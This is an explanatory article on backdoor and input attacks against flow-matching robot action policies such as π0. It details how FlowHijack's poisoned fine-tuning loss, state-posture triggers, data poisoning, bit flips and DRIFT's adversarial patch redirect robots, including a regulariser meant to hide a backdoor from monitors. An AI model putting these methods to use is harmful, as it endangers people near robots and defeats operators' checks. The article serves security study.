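# Training-time backdoors and test-time input attacks on generative action policies: why their attack windows differ

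## How does a generative policy produce an action?

A generative action policy is a robot controller that starts with random noise and, guided by camera images, turns it into a short run of motor commands over several denoising steps. Researchers have attacked such policies in two ways that appear to have opposite requirements. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) retrained a policy to hide a harmful response in its weights, and the attack worked reliably only when its loss (the score an optimiser tries to improve) covered a wide early stretch of the denoising. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) left the weights unchanged and altered a small part of a camera image, and its attack was strongest when its loss covered only the first denoising step.

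Both teams attacked π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence, and Tae and Lee also attacked its successor, π0.5. A VLA maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions.

### From observation to action chunk

π0 takes in two or three colour images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and the robot's own joint angles. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, built it from two parts: a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, which processes the images and the instruction, and a much smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, which produces the movement. The output is an action chunk, meaning a sequence of consecutive actions that the model generates together. In π0 a chunk holds 50 of them. For a single arm, one action is typically seven numbers, which *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance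 for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) lists as three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. So the thing that emerges from the noise is a block of some 350 meaningful numbers.

The usual reason given for starting from noise is that one scene often permits several good movements. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must push a block and can go round it on the left or the right. A network that averaged its demonstrations might steer into the middle. A policy that starts from a random draw can learn both routes and commit to one on each attempt.

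π0 learns to do this by flow matching. During training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes the two:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the flow time, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action). As $\tau$ grows, the mixture travels in a straight line from the noise to the action, and differentiating with respect to $\tau$ gives its velocity, $A-\varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the flow time and the observation $o$, and training pushes its output towards that velocity:

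$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o,\tau)-(A-\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

The average is over demonstrations, noise draws and values of $\tau$. The network learns a velocity field, a function that assigns a direction and speed of change to every partly denoised chunk. The observation and instruction that guide this function are called its conditioning.

Black and colleagues draw $\tau$ from a skewed Beta distribution that favours the noisy end. Their formula puts about 54% of training samples below $\tau=0.4$, compared with 40% under even sampling. They reason that a camera image narrows down the right action far more than a caption narrows down a picture, so predicting the average action from noise alone is harder and more valuable to learn than predicting the average picture in image generation.

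To generate an action, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the field in $K$ equal steps. This is Euler's method for solving a differential equation:

$$A^{\tau+1/K}=A^\tau+\tfrac{1}{K}\,v_\theta(A^\tau,o,\tau)$$

π0 normally uses $K=10$. Numbering the denoising steps $k=0,1,\dots,9$, step $k$ evaluates the field at $\tau=k/10$, and $k=0$ is the step that starts from pure noise.

Suppose one number in the chunk should be 0.6 and its noise draw is −0.4. The velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, so the first step moves the number to −0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.3, and nine more steps at the same velocity bring it to 0.6. If the first velocity is corrupted to 0.5, the first step moves the number to −0.35 instead, an error of 0.05. If the later velocities stay at 1.0, the error remains and the final value is 0.55. If the network instead outputs the velocity needed to reach 0.6 from the new position, which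 is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, the error is gone by the last step. The error can also grow if the displaced chunk falls in a region where the velocity field leads to a different action. The update rule allows all three outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the trained network.

The first evaluation of the field carries a great deal of information. At $\tau=0$ the mixture contains nothing about the action, so the best the network can do is predict the average action for the current observation, minus the noise. One full-length step from there lands on that average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, replaced ten steps with one in the released π0 and π0.5 models. On three of the four task suites, π0's success rate did not change, and on the suite of long tasks it fell from 85.6% to 82.2%. π0.5 did slightly better with one step than with ten on the long tasks (95.6%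 against 94.2%). The observation usually leaves so little variation in the action that the average is a good action. The starting noise still has some effect, though. In π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* (2026) found that the same noise draw biases the action in similar directions under different observations.

π0 encodes the images and the instruction once per chunk, stores the result, and reuses it in all ten denoising steps. Only the action expert's part of the calculation runs again at each step. Anything in those images, including an attacker's changes, therefore conditions every step of that chunk.

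Flow time often runs in the opposite direction in code. The π0 implementation in OpenTau, an open-source code library, places noise at time 1 and the action at time 0, trains on noise minus action, and takes steps of −1/K. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes the same convention in the LeRobot library's versions of π0 and SmolVLA, a smaller model. A range written here as $\tau\le 0.4$ becomes $t\ge 0.6$ in such code. The π0 paper mixes the two conventions. It gives the target as $\varepsilon-A$, but its Euler rule adds the velocity as $\tau$ rises from 0 to 1, which would move the chunk away from the action. The correct target for that rule is $A-\varepsilon$, which FlowHijack and DRIFT both give.

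### Diffusion policies and token policies

Diffusion policies are similar, but the network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted chunk instead of a velocity, and generation removes a portion of that predicted noise at each step. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) writes the corrupted chunk as $\alpha_k A+\sigma_k\varepsilon$, and flow matching's straight-line mixture is the special case with weights $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. The larger difference is in sampling, where Chi and colleagues add a little fresh random noise at every denoising step. A chunk can therefore still drift from one possible movement towards another during generation, whereas π0's usual sampler is random only in its starting point. This difference is a design choice, since *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) also injects noise at each step of a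 flow-matching policy. Diffusion papers also tend to count steps down from $K$ at pure noise to 0 at the finished action.

OpenVLA, a widely used token policy, divides the range of each action dimension into bins and predicts the bins one after another, as a language model predicts words. Its training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct bins. It has no partly denoised actions or flow time, so an attacker has no denoising steps to target. Attacks designed around its bins also do not carry over directly to π0.

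### Acting on part of a chunk

The robot usually executes only the first part of a chunk, without checking its cameras, then discards the rest, takes a new observation and generates another chunk from new noise. Chi and colleagues chose this design because a chunk keeps the motion consistent while frequent replanning lets the robot react to surprises. Black and colleagues had their 20 Hz arms execute 16 actions (0.8 seconds) between observations and their 50 Hz robots execute 25 (0.5 seconds). In Tae and Lee's experiments, the robot replans after only 5 of the 50 actions in a chunk.

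At that rate, a task lasting 100 control steps involves 20 chunks and 200 denoising steps. An object that appears just after an observation has no effect until the next one. An object that stays in view affects every chunk, each of which starts from wherever the previous actions left the arm. Replanning gives a robot chances to recover from a single bad chunk but helps much less against a persistent disturbance.

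### What "when" means in an attack

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be an object, a pattern, a phrase or a particular state of the scene. Without it, the model performs its tasks about as well as one without a backdoor. FlowHijack is a backdoor. A test-time input attack changes the inputs to a deployed model without changing its weights. DRIFT is a test-time attack that uses a universal patch, a single image region optimised in advance and reused unchanged across scenes and tasks.

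The attack window is the set of denoising steps, or the range of $\tau$, over which the attacker computes the attack's loss. FlowHijack draws $\tau$ at random from the range $\tau=0$ to $\tau=0.4$. On a ten-step grid, this range includes the starting points of steps 0 to 4. DRIFT uses only $\tau=0$, the start of step $k=0$.

The attack window is easy to confuse with two other senses of "when". One is when the attacker has access. FlowHijack's attacker acts during fine-tuning, before deployment. DRIFT's attacker works on a finished model, computes the patch offline from a copy of the weights, and then only needs to get the patch into the camera's view. The labels "training-time" and "test-time" refer to when the attacker has access, not to flow time.

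The other is exposure, meaning which denoising steps are conditioned on the trigger or patch while the robot runs. In both attacks, every step is. π0 encodes the image once and uses that encoding in all ten steps, so a trigger in the scene is present in the late steps too, even though FlowHijack's redirecting loss did not cover them. DRIFT's patch is also present at every step, because the evaluation adds it to the wrist-camera image before each new chunk. DRIFT attacks only the first step in the sense that Tae and Lee optimised the patch against that step. In a separate diagnostic, they gave one denoising step the patched image and the others a clean one, but a sticker on a gripper cannot do this because it requires access to the policy's internal computation.

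The puzzle, then, concerns optimisation: given that the altered image will reach every step anyway, over which steps should the attacker compute the loss?

### LIBERO and the two success rates

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed for studying how robots learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The simulator checks success mechanically, against conditions such as whether a drawer is open or one object is on another, so an episode either succeeds or fails. Attack papers generally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten:

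- **Spatial:** the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location.
- **Object:** the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- **Goal:** the objects and layout stay fixed, and only the instructed goal changes.
- **Long:** the tasks have many stages. Some papers call this suite LIBERO-10.

In LIBERO's original scheme the fourth suite was a set of 100 tasks, of which Long is the ten-task portion set aside for evaluation.

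The clean success rate is the share of tasks a policy completes with no trigger or patch present. The attack success rate (ASR) sounds equally simple, but the two papers define it differently. For An and colleagues it is the share of tasks that fail when the trigger is present. Tae and Lee measure how much of the clean success the attack removes. Writing $S_c$ for clean success and $S_a$ for success under attack:

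$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{FlowHijack}}=1-S_a,\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{DRIFT}}=\frac{S_c-S_a}{S_c}$$

If a policy completes 85% of its tasks when not under attack, an attack with no effect scores 15% under FlowHijack's formula, because the policy would have failed those tasks anyway. The same attack scores zero under DRIFT's formula, and the score can be negative if the policy does better under attack. FlowHijack's score is never the lower of the two, and the gap closes as clean success or attack success approaches 100%. Comparing two near-total attacks across the formulas is therefore fairly safe, but comparing mid-range results is not. For example, one FlowHijack result on the long tasks, an ASR of 64.4% for a model with 82.8% clean success, is about 57% under DRIFT's formula.

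That conversion assumes An and colleagues computed ASR as they defined it, but one of their results casts doubt on this. When they trained without the loss that implants the backdoor, the model completed 84.4% of the long tasks cleanly, so under their definition a trigger with no effect should have scored an ASR of around 16%. They report exactly 0%. Perhaps they counted only tasks the model could otherwise solve, which would bring their measure close to Tae and Lee's, but they do not explain the figure.

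Both definitions count failures of any kind, so a robot that misses the bowl by a centimetre scores the same as one that freezes or swings across the table. Neither measures whether the robot made a movement the attacker had chosen.

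## What access does each attack need, and when?

To build a robot policy, people record demonstrations, a laboratory pretrains a general model on them, and another team fine-tunes that model for particular tasks and may publish the result. An operator then installs the weights on a robot, whose cameras supply a new image for every action chunk. FlowHijack's attacker acts during fine-tuning and DRIFT's attacker has access only to the finished robot, but researchers have built attacks for the other stages too. The stage matters for the puzzle about denoising steps because some attackers cannot control the attack window.

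### Poisoned demonstrations

An attacker who can supply or edit demonstrations but cannot influence training is limited to data-only poisoning. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version on behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. They used Car Racing, a driving game with small images and five possible actions, with demonstrations from a trained agent. They added a small coloured square to some of the frames in which the agent was accelerating and left every recorded action unchanged. This is called a clean-label attack because each poisoned example still pairs a scene with the action the demonstrator took. A network trained on this data can still learn to treat the square as a cue to accelerate.

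Marking 5% of the accelerating frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, made the trained network accelerate 96.5% of the time when the square appeared, measured over ten training runs. The rate was 30.8% in the comparison without the square. The average score in ordinary driving was 839 against 841, so a developer who checked only normal performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

The setting was easy for the attacker because the network chooses directly among five actions, with no denoising, and the target action already made up nearly half of the demonstrations. Kalra and colleagues also gave the attacker considerable access at test time, allowing 100 insertions of the square into the car's visual feed per test. Insertions at random moments did little damage, lowering the score from 833 to 795. The score fell to −4,732 when the attacker could read the network's action probabilities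 and waited until some action other than accelerating had a probability close to 1. This attacker never sees the weights, but it can read the policy's outputs and edit its images while it runs, neither of which DRIFT's attacker can do.

World models offer a less direct way to poison data. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next in a scene, and robot developers use such models to generate extra demonstrations or as a practice environment. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that sells recordings of robots. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a policy trained directly on them works normally. But the seller has made small changes to the pixels that cause the customer's world model to predict wrongly when it starts from the altered frames. The harmful material first appears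 in the synthetic data, after the customer has inspected the purchase.

Rathbun and colleagues carried out this attack on a policy that learned by trial and error inside DINO World Model, on a simple task of getting past a wall to a goal. They altered 5% of the starting states so that the world model's predictions failed unless the policy took the attacker's chosen action. Across five training runs, the resulting policies did as well as unpoisoned ones when no trigger was present, and headed for a corner when it was. The basic method was not enough for a different world model, r2Dreamer, so the researchers added a loss term and altered 25% of the data.

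For VLAs, they showed only the first half of the attack. They tried to make Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large video-generating world model, show a robot handling a dangerous object when the instruction asked for something harmless. Over nine objects, this worked in about 42% of generated videos when the camera angle was unfamiliar to the model and the instruction was vague. With a familiar angle and a specific instruction, it worked in about 4%. They did not train a VLA on the videos because too many showed impossible grasps or objects appearing from nowhere, and because the network meant to recover the robot's actions from video generalised badly.

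The seller in this scenario never touches the customer's training code but needs gradients from the customer's world model. Rathbun and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that training Cosmos-Predict 2.5 took 4,096 high-end GPUs, so most robot developers will probably use a public world model that an attacker can also download. An attacker who controls only the data may therefore still know something about the models.

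### A backdoor needs two events

An attacker must first implant a backdoor, and its trigger must later appear in front of the deployed robot. These steps may happen months apart and involve different people. The trigger may also appear by chance. For example, FlowHijack's triggers include an upturned cup and an open drawer, which can occur in a kitchen during normal use. An attacker who relies on chance doesn't need to visit the site but can't control when the robot fails.

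*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the posture in which the arm starts its task as the trigger, rather than something added to the scene. A VLA such as π0 receives the robot's joint angles along with the images, so a slightly unusual starting posture can activate the backdoor. The paper's hypothetical attacker is a maintenance technician with legitimate access to the robot, who resets the joints during routine calibration.

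State Backdoor is also a data-only attack. Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training demonstrations by pairing the chosen posture with actions that fail the task. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the victim's model or training process, so they searched for the posture using a surrogate, the attacker's own stand-in model. The choice of surrogate made little difference in a test with five surrogates and three victim models, where average ASR stayed between 89% and 91%.

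Guo and colleagues tested five policies on a low-cost six-joint arm, using real tasks such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. On π0, State Backdoor's ASR was 94–96% across the tasks, and clean success was 94–97%, compared with 96–100% for the unpoisoned model. On Diffusion Policy, its ASR was 90–94%. BadVLA, an earlier backdoor that uses a visible object as its trigger, reached only 66–76% on π0. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in lighting and viewpoint, which alter how an object looks but not what the joint sensors read. Their results in the LIBERO simulation, where the lighting is constant, fit that explanation. There, State Backdoor reached 82–89% on π0 and BadVLA reached 83–89%.

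In simulation, Guo and colleagues report an ASR of 43.2% for Diffusion Policy on the long tasks, although the same model failed 53.9% of those tasks with no trigger. This raises the same doubt about the ASR formula as FlowHijack's unexplained 0%.

A trigger based on the arm's starting posture may directly affect only the first few action chunks, because the arm leaves that posture as soon as it moves. A cup on the table, by contrast, can condition every chunk of an episode. After the first few chunks, a failure triggered by posture has to result from where the early actions have taken the arm, or from what the policy does once the arm is in an unfamiliar position.

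### Control of the training objective

When a victim trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations, the ordinary training loss is in effect a weighted sum. If a fraction $\rho$ of the examples are poisoned, training minimises, on average,

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,L_{\text{poison}}$$

A data-only attacker chooses $\rho$ and the content of the poisoned examples, and the victim controls everything else. The benchmark study *AttackVLA* (2025) describes its own backdoor with an objective of two terms, one that preserves normal performance and one that implants the attacker's behaviour. An attacker who runs the training can also change the weights of the terms, add new ones, or choose which flow times each term covers.

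An and colleagues assume this greater access. Their attacker downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on partly poisoned data with a modified loss, and publishes the result as a high-performing variant. FlowHijack's attack window comes from the modified loss.

A data-only attacker cannot set such a window, because the victim's code draws $\tau$ the same way for poisoned and clean demonstrations, from the whole range between noise and finished action. FlowHijack's finding about the width of the window therefore applies to attackers who control the objective. The State Backdoor results on π0 show that a backdoor can also work without a special window.

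*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the extra control helps an attacker. Its goal is harder, since the trigger must make the robot complete a different task chosen by the attacker, such as moving a cup when told to move a bowl. With 1% of the data poisoned, two earlier methods that use ordinary mixed training got π0 to do this in 13.3% and 17.9% of attempts. Huang and colleagues' method reached 78.3%, with clean success at 91.1%. It uses gradients from the model to improve the trigger object, and it separates the updates from clean and poisoned examples so that the clean 99% do not outweigh the poisoned 1%. Because the method changes both the trigger and the training, the gap cannot be attributed to control of training alone.

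The amount of poison needed depends on the attacker's goal. Poisoning about 2% of the training data was enough to tie one common action to a coloured square, but with ordinary training, 1% was far too little to teach a whole substitute task.

An attacker may also control training much earlier, before a laboratory or company distributes its base model. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Inject Once Survive Later*, with an attack called INFUSE. The attacker has full control of the base model until its release and none afterwards, so the backdoor must survive users' fine-tuning on their own clean data. They found that such fine-tuning changes the vision and language parts of a model 100 to 1,000 times less than parts such as the action head, which produces the movements, so they confined the backdoor to the stable parts. After clean fine-tuning of OpenVLA on the four LIBERO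 suites, ASR averaged 95.3%, against 31.7% for BadVLA. They calculated ASR with a third formula, which multiplies the relative fall in success under the trigger by the proportion of normal clean success that the model retains.

### Flipping bits in a deployed model

FlowHijack changes the weights before release, while DRIFT never changes them. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in between, in which an attacker implants a backdoor in a finished model by flipping 68 bits of its stored weights, with no retraining.

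The attacker needs a copy of the model, including its weights and internal activations, and some images of scenes with and without the trigger object. The attacker uses that copy to search for which bits to flip, then has to flip the same bits in the robot's copy and place the object where the cameras will see it. The flipped bits stay fixed from then on.

A backdoor made this way has to be conditional, which is the difficult part because the same weights process every image. Zhao and colleagues split the 68 bits between a selector and an amplifier. The selector uses 60 bits to adjust a single channel in a layer that passes visual information towards the part of the network that produces actions. The channel then gives a strong positive value where the image shows the trigger and a negative value elsewhere. The activation function that follows lets positive values through and pushes negative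 ones towards zero, so the channel's output is close to zero when the trigger is absent. The amplifier uses the other 8 bits, all in one weight that carries the channel's output onward, to turn the channel's response to the trigger into a large disturbance.

In an experiment on GR00T N1.7, a model that generates actions by flow matching, the attack needed both the selector and the amplifier to work. With the trigger object in view, the unmodified model completed 95.0% of the spatial tasks. The model completed 95.0% with only the selector's flips, 94.75% with only the amplifier's, and 7.5% with both sets.

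Zhao and colleagues also attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs a continuous action chunk in one pass. Across the two models and four LIBERO suites, ASR was between 90.22% and 100%. They calculated it with essentially the same formula as Zhou and colleagues. Clean success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and success in scenes with other added objects fell by at most 6. Flipping the same number of bits at random reduced success to zero everywhere, so it disabled the models instead of creating a backdoor. A search that optimised the whole module together, instead of in two parts, achieved an ASR of 0.26%. The trigger in the main tests was a mug of a particular colour, but the selector sometimes mistook mugs of a similar colour for it, which lowered success to between 65% and 83%.

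On GR00T N1.7, the flips alter the conditioning that goes into the action generator, and the search for the amplifier scored candidates by how far the predicted actions moved. The procedure does not target a particular denoising step.

Zhao and colleagues cite Rowhammer as a way to flip the bits. In this technique, a program reads certain rows of computer memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows change. They use it as motivation and report no hardware attack of their own. They measured the effect of 68 chosen flips, assuming the attacker can make all of them and no others. They ran a separate search for each combination of model and task suite, so the attacker has to know which weights the robot runs and roughly what work it does. An attacker able to overwrite the whole weight file would not need Rowhammer or the search, and could install a retrained model instead. The survey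 *Physical AI* (2026) lists model updates among the things an attacker can compromise during operation without altering training data.

### From finished model to camera frame

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) classifies attacks on a running robot by whether they come through its instructions, its visual or digital inputs, or its physical surroundings. Most of the strong ones require access to the model beforehand but not at the moment of use, although attacks of this kind are commonly described as needing no access at all.

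DRIFT's offline step requires white-box access (the architecture and weights): Tae and Lee used the frozen policy's gradients on a pool of 696 camera frames. The gradients must come from the model under attack, because a patch made for π0 or π0.5 mostly fails on the other. *Physical AI* warns that EDPA, a patch method its inventors call model-agnostic, still requires an image encoder's internal representations, although it works without the action-generating part of the policy. Some attacks only send queries, including one the survey mentions on a commercial four-legged robot.

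Attackers on the visual input also differ in how much of it they control. A fixed patch demands the least at run time. The attacker prints it, attaches it, and leaves, but the same pixels must work for every scene and every draw of starting noise. A perturbation recomputed for each frame can suit the current scene, but the attacker must read the live image, run an optimisation, and write the result back before the policy uses it. If the robot takes 20 actions a second and replans after every five, the attacker has a quarter of a second to do this. An attacker with full control of the camera stream can replace the image, for instance with an old recording, and may need no gradients to make the robot fail. But getting that control means breaking into the robot's computer or network, which is much harder than putting a sticker on a gripper.

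The table sets these attackers side by side. The two rows without a named attack describe general cases.

| Attack | What is changed | Knowledge needed | Moment of access | What must happen at run time | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing poisoning | Some training images | The dataset | Before training | Someone inserts the trigger into the visual feed; good timing also needs the policy's outputs | Anyone who trains on the data |
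| World-model poisoning | Pixels in recordings that look safe | Gradients of the customer's world model | Before the customer generates synthetic data | The trigger appears in view | Customers who feed the recordings to that world model |
| State Backdoor | Some demonstrations, including their actions | The dataset and a surrogate model | Before fine-tuning | Someone sets the arm's starting posture | Anyone who trains on the data and whose robot the attacker can reach |
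| INFUSE | Weights of a base model | Full control of its training | Before distribution | The trigger object appears | Everyone who adapts the base model |
| FlowHijack | Weights, through poisoned data and a modified loss | Full control of fine-tuning | Before publication of the fine-tuned model | The trigger object or scene appears, perhaps by chance | Everyone who downloads that model |
| FlipVLA | 68 bits of the stored weights | Weights and activations of the exact model | After installation | The trigger object appears | The robots whose memory the attacker can alter |
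| DRIFT | A small part of the wrist-camera image | Gradients of the deployed model, beforehand | After training, with one visit to the robot | The patch stays in view | The robots that carry the patch |
| Perturbation for each frame | The current image | Usually gradients, during operation | Continuous | The attacker reads and rewrites images in time | The robot under attack |
| Control of the camera stream | Any or all of the image | Possibly none of the model | Continuous | The attacker keeps control of the stream | The robot under attack |

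### Which attacker is more realistic?

FlowHijack and DRIFT disagree about how practical it is to poison fine-tuning. In FlowHijack, An and colleagues call this scenario "highly realistic" because developers publish VLA models openly and encourage others to adapt them. In DRIFT, Tae and Lee call it "a fundamentally stronger and less practical threat model" than an attack on a frozen policy. "Stronger" here means that the scenario assumes more about what the attacker can do: FlowHijack's attacker must control a training run and get victims to use the resulting model, while DRIFT's attacker only reads weights that somebody else has trained.

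An and colleagues' judgement depends on how people obtain their models. If operators download fine-tuned weights from strangers and run them unchanged, the attacker doesn't need to break into any system, and one upload can reach many robots. If operators download only from the original developer, the attack cannot reach them. Some users may also download the poisoned model and then train it further. Zhou and colleagues object to BadVLA on this point, calling it unrealistic to assume that attackers can influence users' own fine-tuning. The objection applies less directly to FlowHijack, whose attacker finishes the work before release. In An and colleagues' tests, 10,000 steps of further training on clean data reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 67.7% on the goal tasks and from 73.3% to 55.6% on the spatial tasks.

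Buyers can inspect published data, and Rathbun and colleagues argue that they can easily spot dangerous movements in a set of demonstrations. This is a problem for State Backdoor, whose poisoned examples contain failing actions, but hardly for the Car Racing attack, whose actions are all genuine. FlowHijack's attacker avoids data inspection by releasing only the weights.

Tae and Lee's judgement depends on two conditions: the attacker must have the weights that the robot actually runs, and someone must be able to touch the gripper. They met the first by using publicly released checkpoints. They did not test the second, because they pasted the patch into simulated images, always in the same place, and did not try a printed sticker under glare, wear or a shifted camera. Guo and colleagues observe that robots of this kind often work in factories and sorting centres that only staff may enter,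 so even a visual trigger for a backdoor would require an insider, a point that applies equally to a sticker.

The openness that An and colleagues cite helps both attackers. An operator who runs a popular fine-tuned model directly from a public site might be running a backdoored model, and anyone making an adversarial patch can compute exact gradients from the same public weights. An operator who starts from a trusted base model and fine-tunes it privately is safer from FlowHijack and keeps the final weights secret. It is uncertain whether that secrecy stops an adversarial patch. Tae and Lee measured transfer only between π0 and π0.5, and a private fine-tune may resemble its public parent much more closely than those two models resemble each other.

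## How does poisoned training redirect a policy?

An attacker who controls fine-tuning can train a policy to act in two different ways in the same situation. In FlowHijack, An and colleagues add training examples in which the image contains a trigger and the target velocity leads to a malicious action instead of the demonstrated one. The trained network produces one velocity field for ordinary images and another for images with the trigger.

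Flow-based generative models outside robotics had already proved vulnerable to this kind of attack. *TrojFlow* (Qi and Xu, 2024) described attacks activated by a pattern in the model's input. In FlowHijack, the pattern is part of the scene in front of the robot.

### The malicious velocity

Write $o^+$ for an observation that contains the trigger and $A^*$ for the malicious action chunk. The loss that implants the backdoor is

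$$L_{\text{BD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o^+,\tau)-(A^*-\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2,\qquad A^\tau=\tau A^*+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

This is the ordinary flow-matching loss with $A^*$ in place of the demonstrated chunk $A$, except that $\tau$ comes only from the attack window, 0 to 0.4.

In the earlier example, a number starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.6, so its velocity is 1.0. If the malicious value is 0.2, the network must learn a velocity of 0.6 when the trigger is visible and 1.0 when it is not. At $\tau=0$ the noisy chunk is pure noise in both cases, so only the observation indicates which velocity the network should output.

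Above $\tau=0.4$, the backdoor loss gives triggered images no target. An and colleagues argue that none is needed, because the early steps set the broad course of a movement and the later ones refine it. They also say that the solver amplifies a small early error into a large final one. They did not measure this amplification, and the earlier worked example showed that the solver alone does not guarantee it. They also did not measure how much the field changes above $\tau=0.4$, where it could change too because the same weights compute the velocity at every flow time.

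### Three losses in one objective

The backdoor loss alone would ruin the policy, so An and colleagues combine it with two others:

$$L=0.9\,L_{\text{FM}}+0.05\,L_{\text{BD}}+0.05\,L_{\text{mimic}}$$

$L_{\text{FM}}$ is the standard flow-matching loss on clean demonstrations, and keeps the robot good at its normal tasks. $L_{\text{mimic}}$ is a regulariser, an extra penalty that restrains what the network learns. It compares the length of the velocity with and without the trigger:

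$$L_{\text{mimic}}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o^+,\tau)\rVert-\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o,\tau)\rVert\,\Big|$$

The penalty adjusts the length of the malicious velocity to match that of the normal velocity, which training treats as fixed. Unlike the backdoor loss, the penalty applies at all flow times.

Two velocities can have the same length but lead to different actions. Suppose a chunk had only two numbers and started at (−0.4, 0). A normal action of (0.6, 0) needs the velocity (1.0, 0), and a malicious action of (0.2, 0.8) needs (0.6, 0.8). Both velocities have length 1, so this malicious action would incur no penalty.

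Denoising ends before the arm executes any action in the chunk, so the length in this formula is not the arm's speed. Only an experiment can show whether matching these lengths also makes the arm move normally. An and colleagues plotted the gripper's speed as the arm put a bowl on a plate. The normal model's speed rose and fell smoothly, peaking at 6–7 metres per second. Without the regulariser, the backdoored model's speed fluctuated sharply and exceeded 20 metres per second. With the regulariser, it stayed close to normal. These values are implausibly high for a tabletop arm, so the units are probably wrong, though the comparison between the curves may still hold. The test covers only one task, and the researchers did not run a speed-based detector on the movements.

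They also removed each loss in turn. Each cell below gives the clean success rate followed by the ASR, both in percent.

| Losses used | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 82.8 / 64.4 | 97.8 / 100 | 98.8 / 73.1 | 96.0 / 100 |
| No standard loss | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| No backdoor loss | 84.4 / 0 | 96.0 / 0 | 97.6 / 0 | 97.1 / 0 |
| No regulariser | 83.1 / 66.7 | 95.6 / 100 | 95.3 / 73.3 | 96.7 / 100 |

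Without the standard loss, the model fails every task whether or not the trigger is present, so its 100% ASR means little. Removing the regulariser barely changes the ASR, which is consistent with the regulariser being there to hide the attack rather than strengthen it. The ASR falls to zero without the backdoor loss, which shows that the attack depends on that loss, although, as noted earlier, those zeros do not fit the stated definition of ASR.

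### A fixed pose or a small offset

An and colleagues tried two malicious actions. In the fixed-pose attack, $A^*$ is the same chunk in every scene, such as one that sends the arm to its home position, so the robot abandons the task and freezes or moves to that pose. In the offset attack, $A^*=A+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small constant shift. The robot still appears to attempt the task, but its gripper closes beside the object.

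For the offset attack, the target velocity is

$$A^*-\varepsilon=(A-\varepsilon)+\delta$$

The network therefore only has to add $\delta$ to its usual output when the trigger is present, whereas the fixed-pose attack requires it to ignore most of what it has learned about the scene.

Small shifts can accumulate into a large error when each action is a movement relative to the last position. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang et al., 2026) calculates that an error of 1 mm per action adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 actions. A robot that replans after five actions would drift only 5 mm before its next observation, but the next chunk would contain the same shift if the trigger were still in view.

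Which attack is easier to notice depends on what the operator monitors. The fixed-pose attack usually leaves the gripper far from where the task should end, so checking the gripper's final position catches it much more often than the offset attack. But Xu and colleagues warn that a constant offset causes a sudden jump in velocity when it begins, which speed and acceleration monitors could detect. FlowHijack's regulariser has no term for the moment the offset begins.

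Huang and colleagues class FlowHijack as an attack that disrupts behaviour, not one that makes the robot complete a different task. The label fits even the fixed-pose attack, since any failure counts towards its attack success rate (ASR).

### What activates the backdoor

The simplest trigger is a block of white pixels, which a network can easily detect but a person can also easily notice. The other triggers are meant to look ordinary. Object-state triggers depend on the condition of an object in the workspace. For example, an upside-down cup activates the backdoor, while the same cup standing upright should not. Scene triggers are things in the background, such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch.

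An and colleagues chose not to put triggers in the written instruction because, they argued, π0 attends more to images. When they added "with cup" to one instruction and removed "bowl" from another, the unpoisoned model completed the intended task both times. This is weak evidence about backdoors, because the unpoisoned model had not been trained on these changes in wording, as a poisoned model would be on its trigger.

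A later experiment suggests that a flow-matching policy can learn to respond to such a word. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, trained SmolVLA to misbehave when the robot's reported joint angles contained a trigger and the instruction ended with a particular marker. The attack succeeded on 66–67% of test frames. It never succeeded when the instruction ended with a different marker, even with the same joint trigger.

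### How BadVLA works

An and colleagues compared FlowHijack with BadVLA, an attack designed for models that do not use flow matching. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) focuses on features, the internal numbers a network converts an image into.

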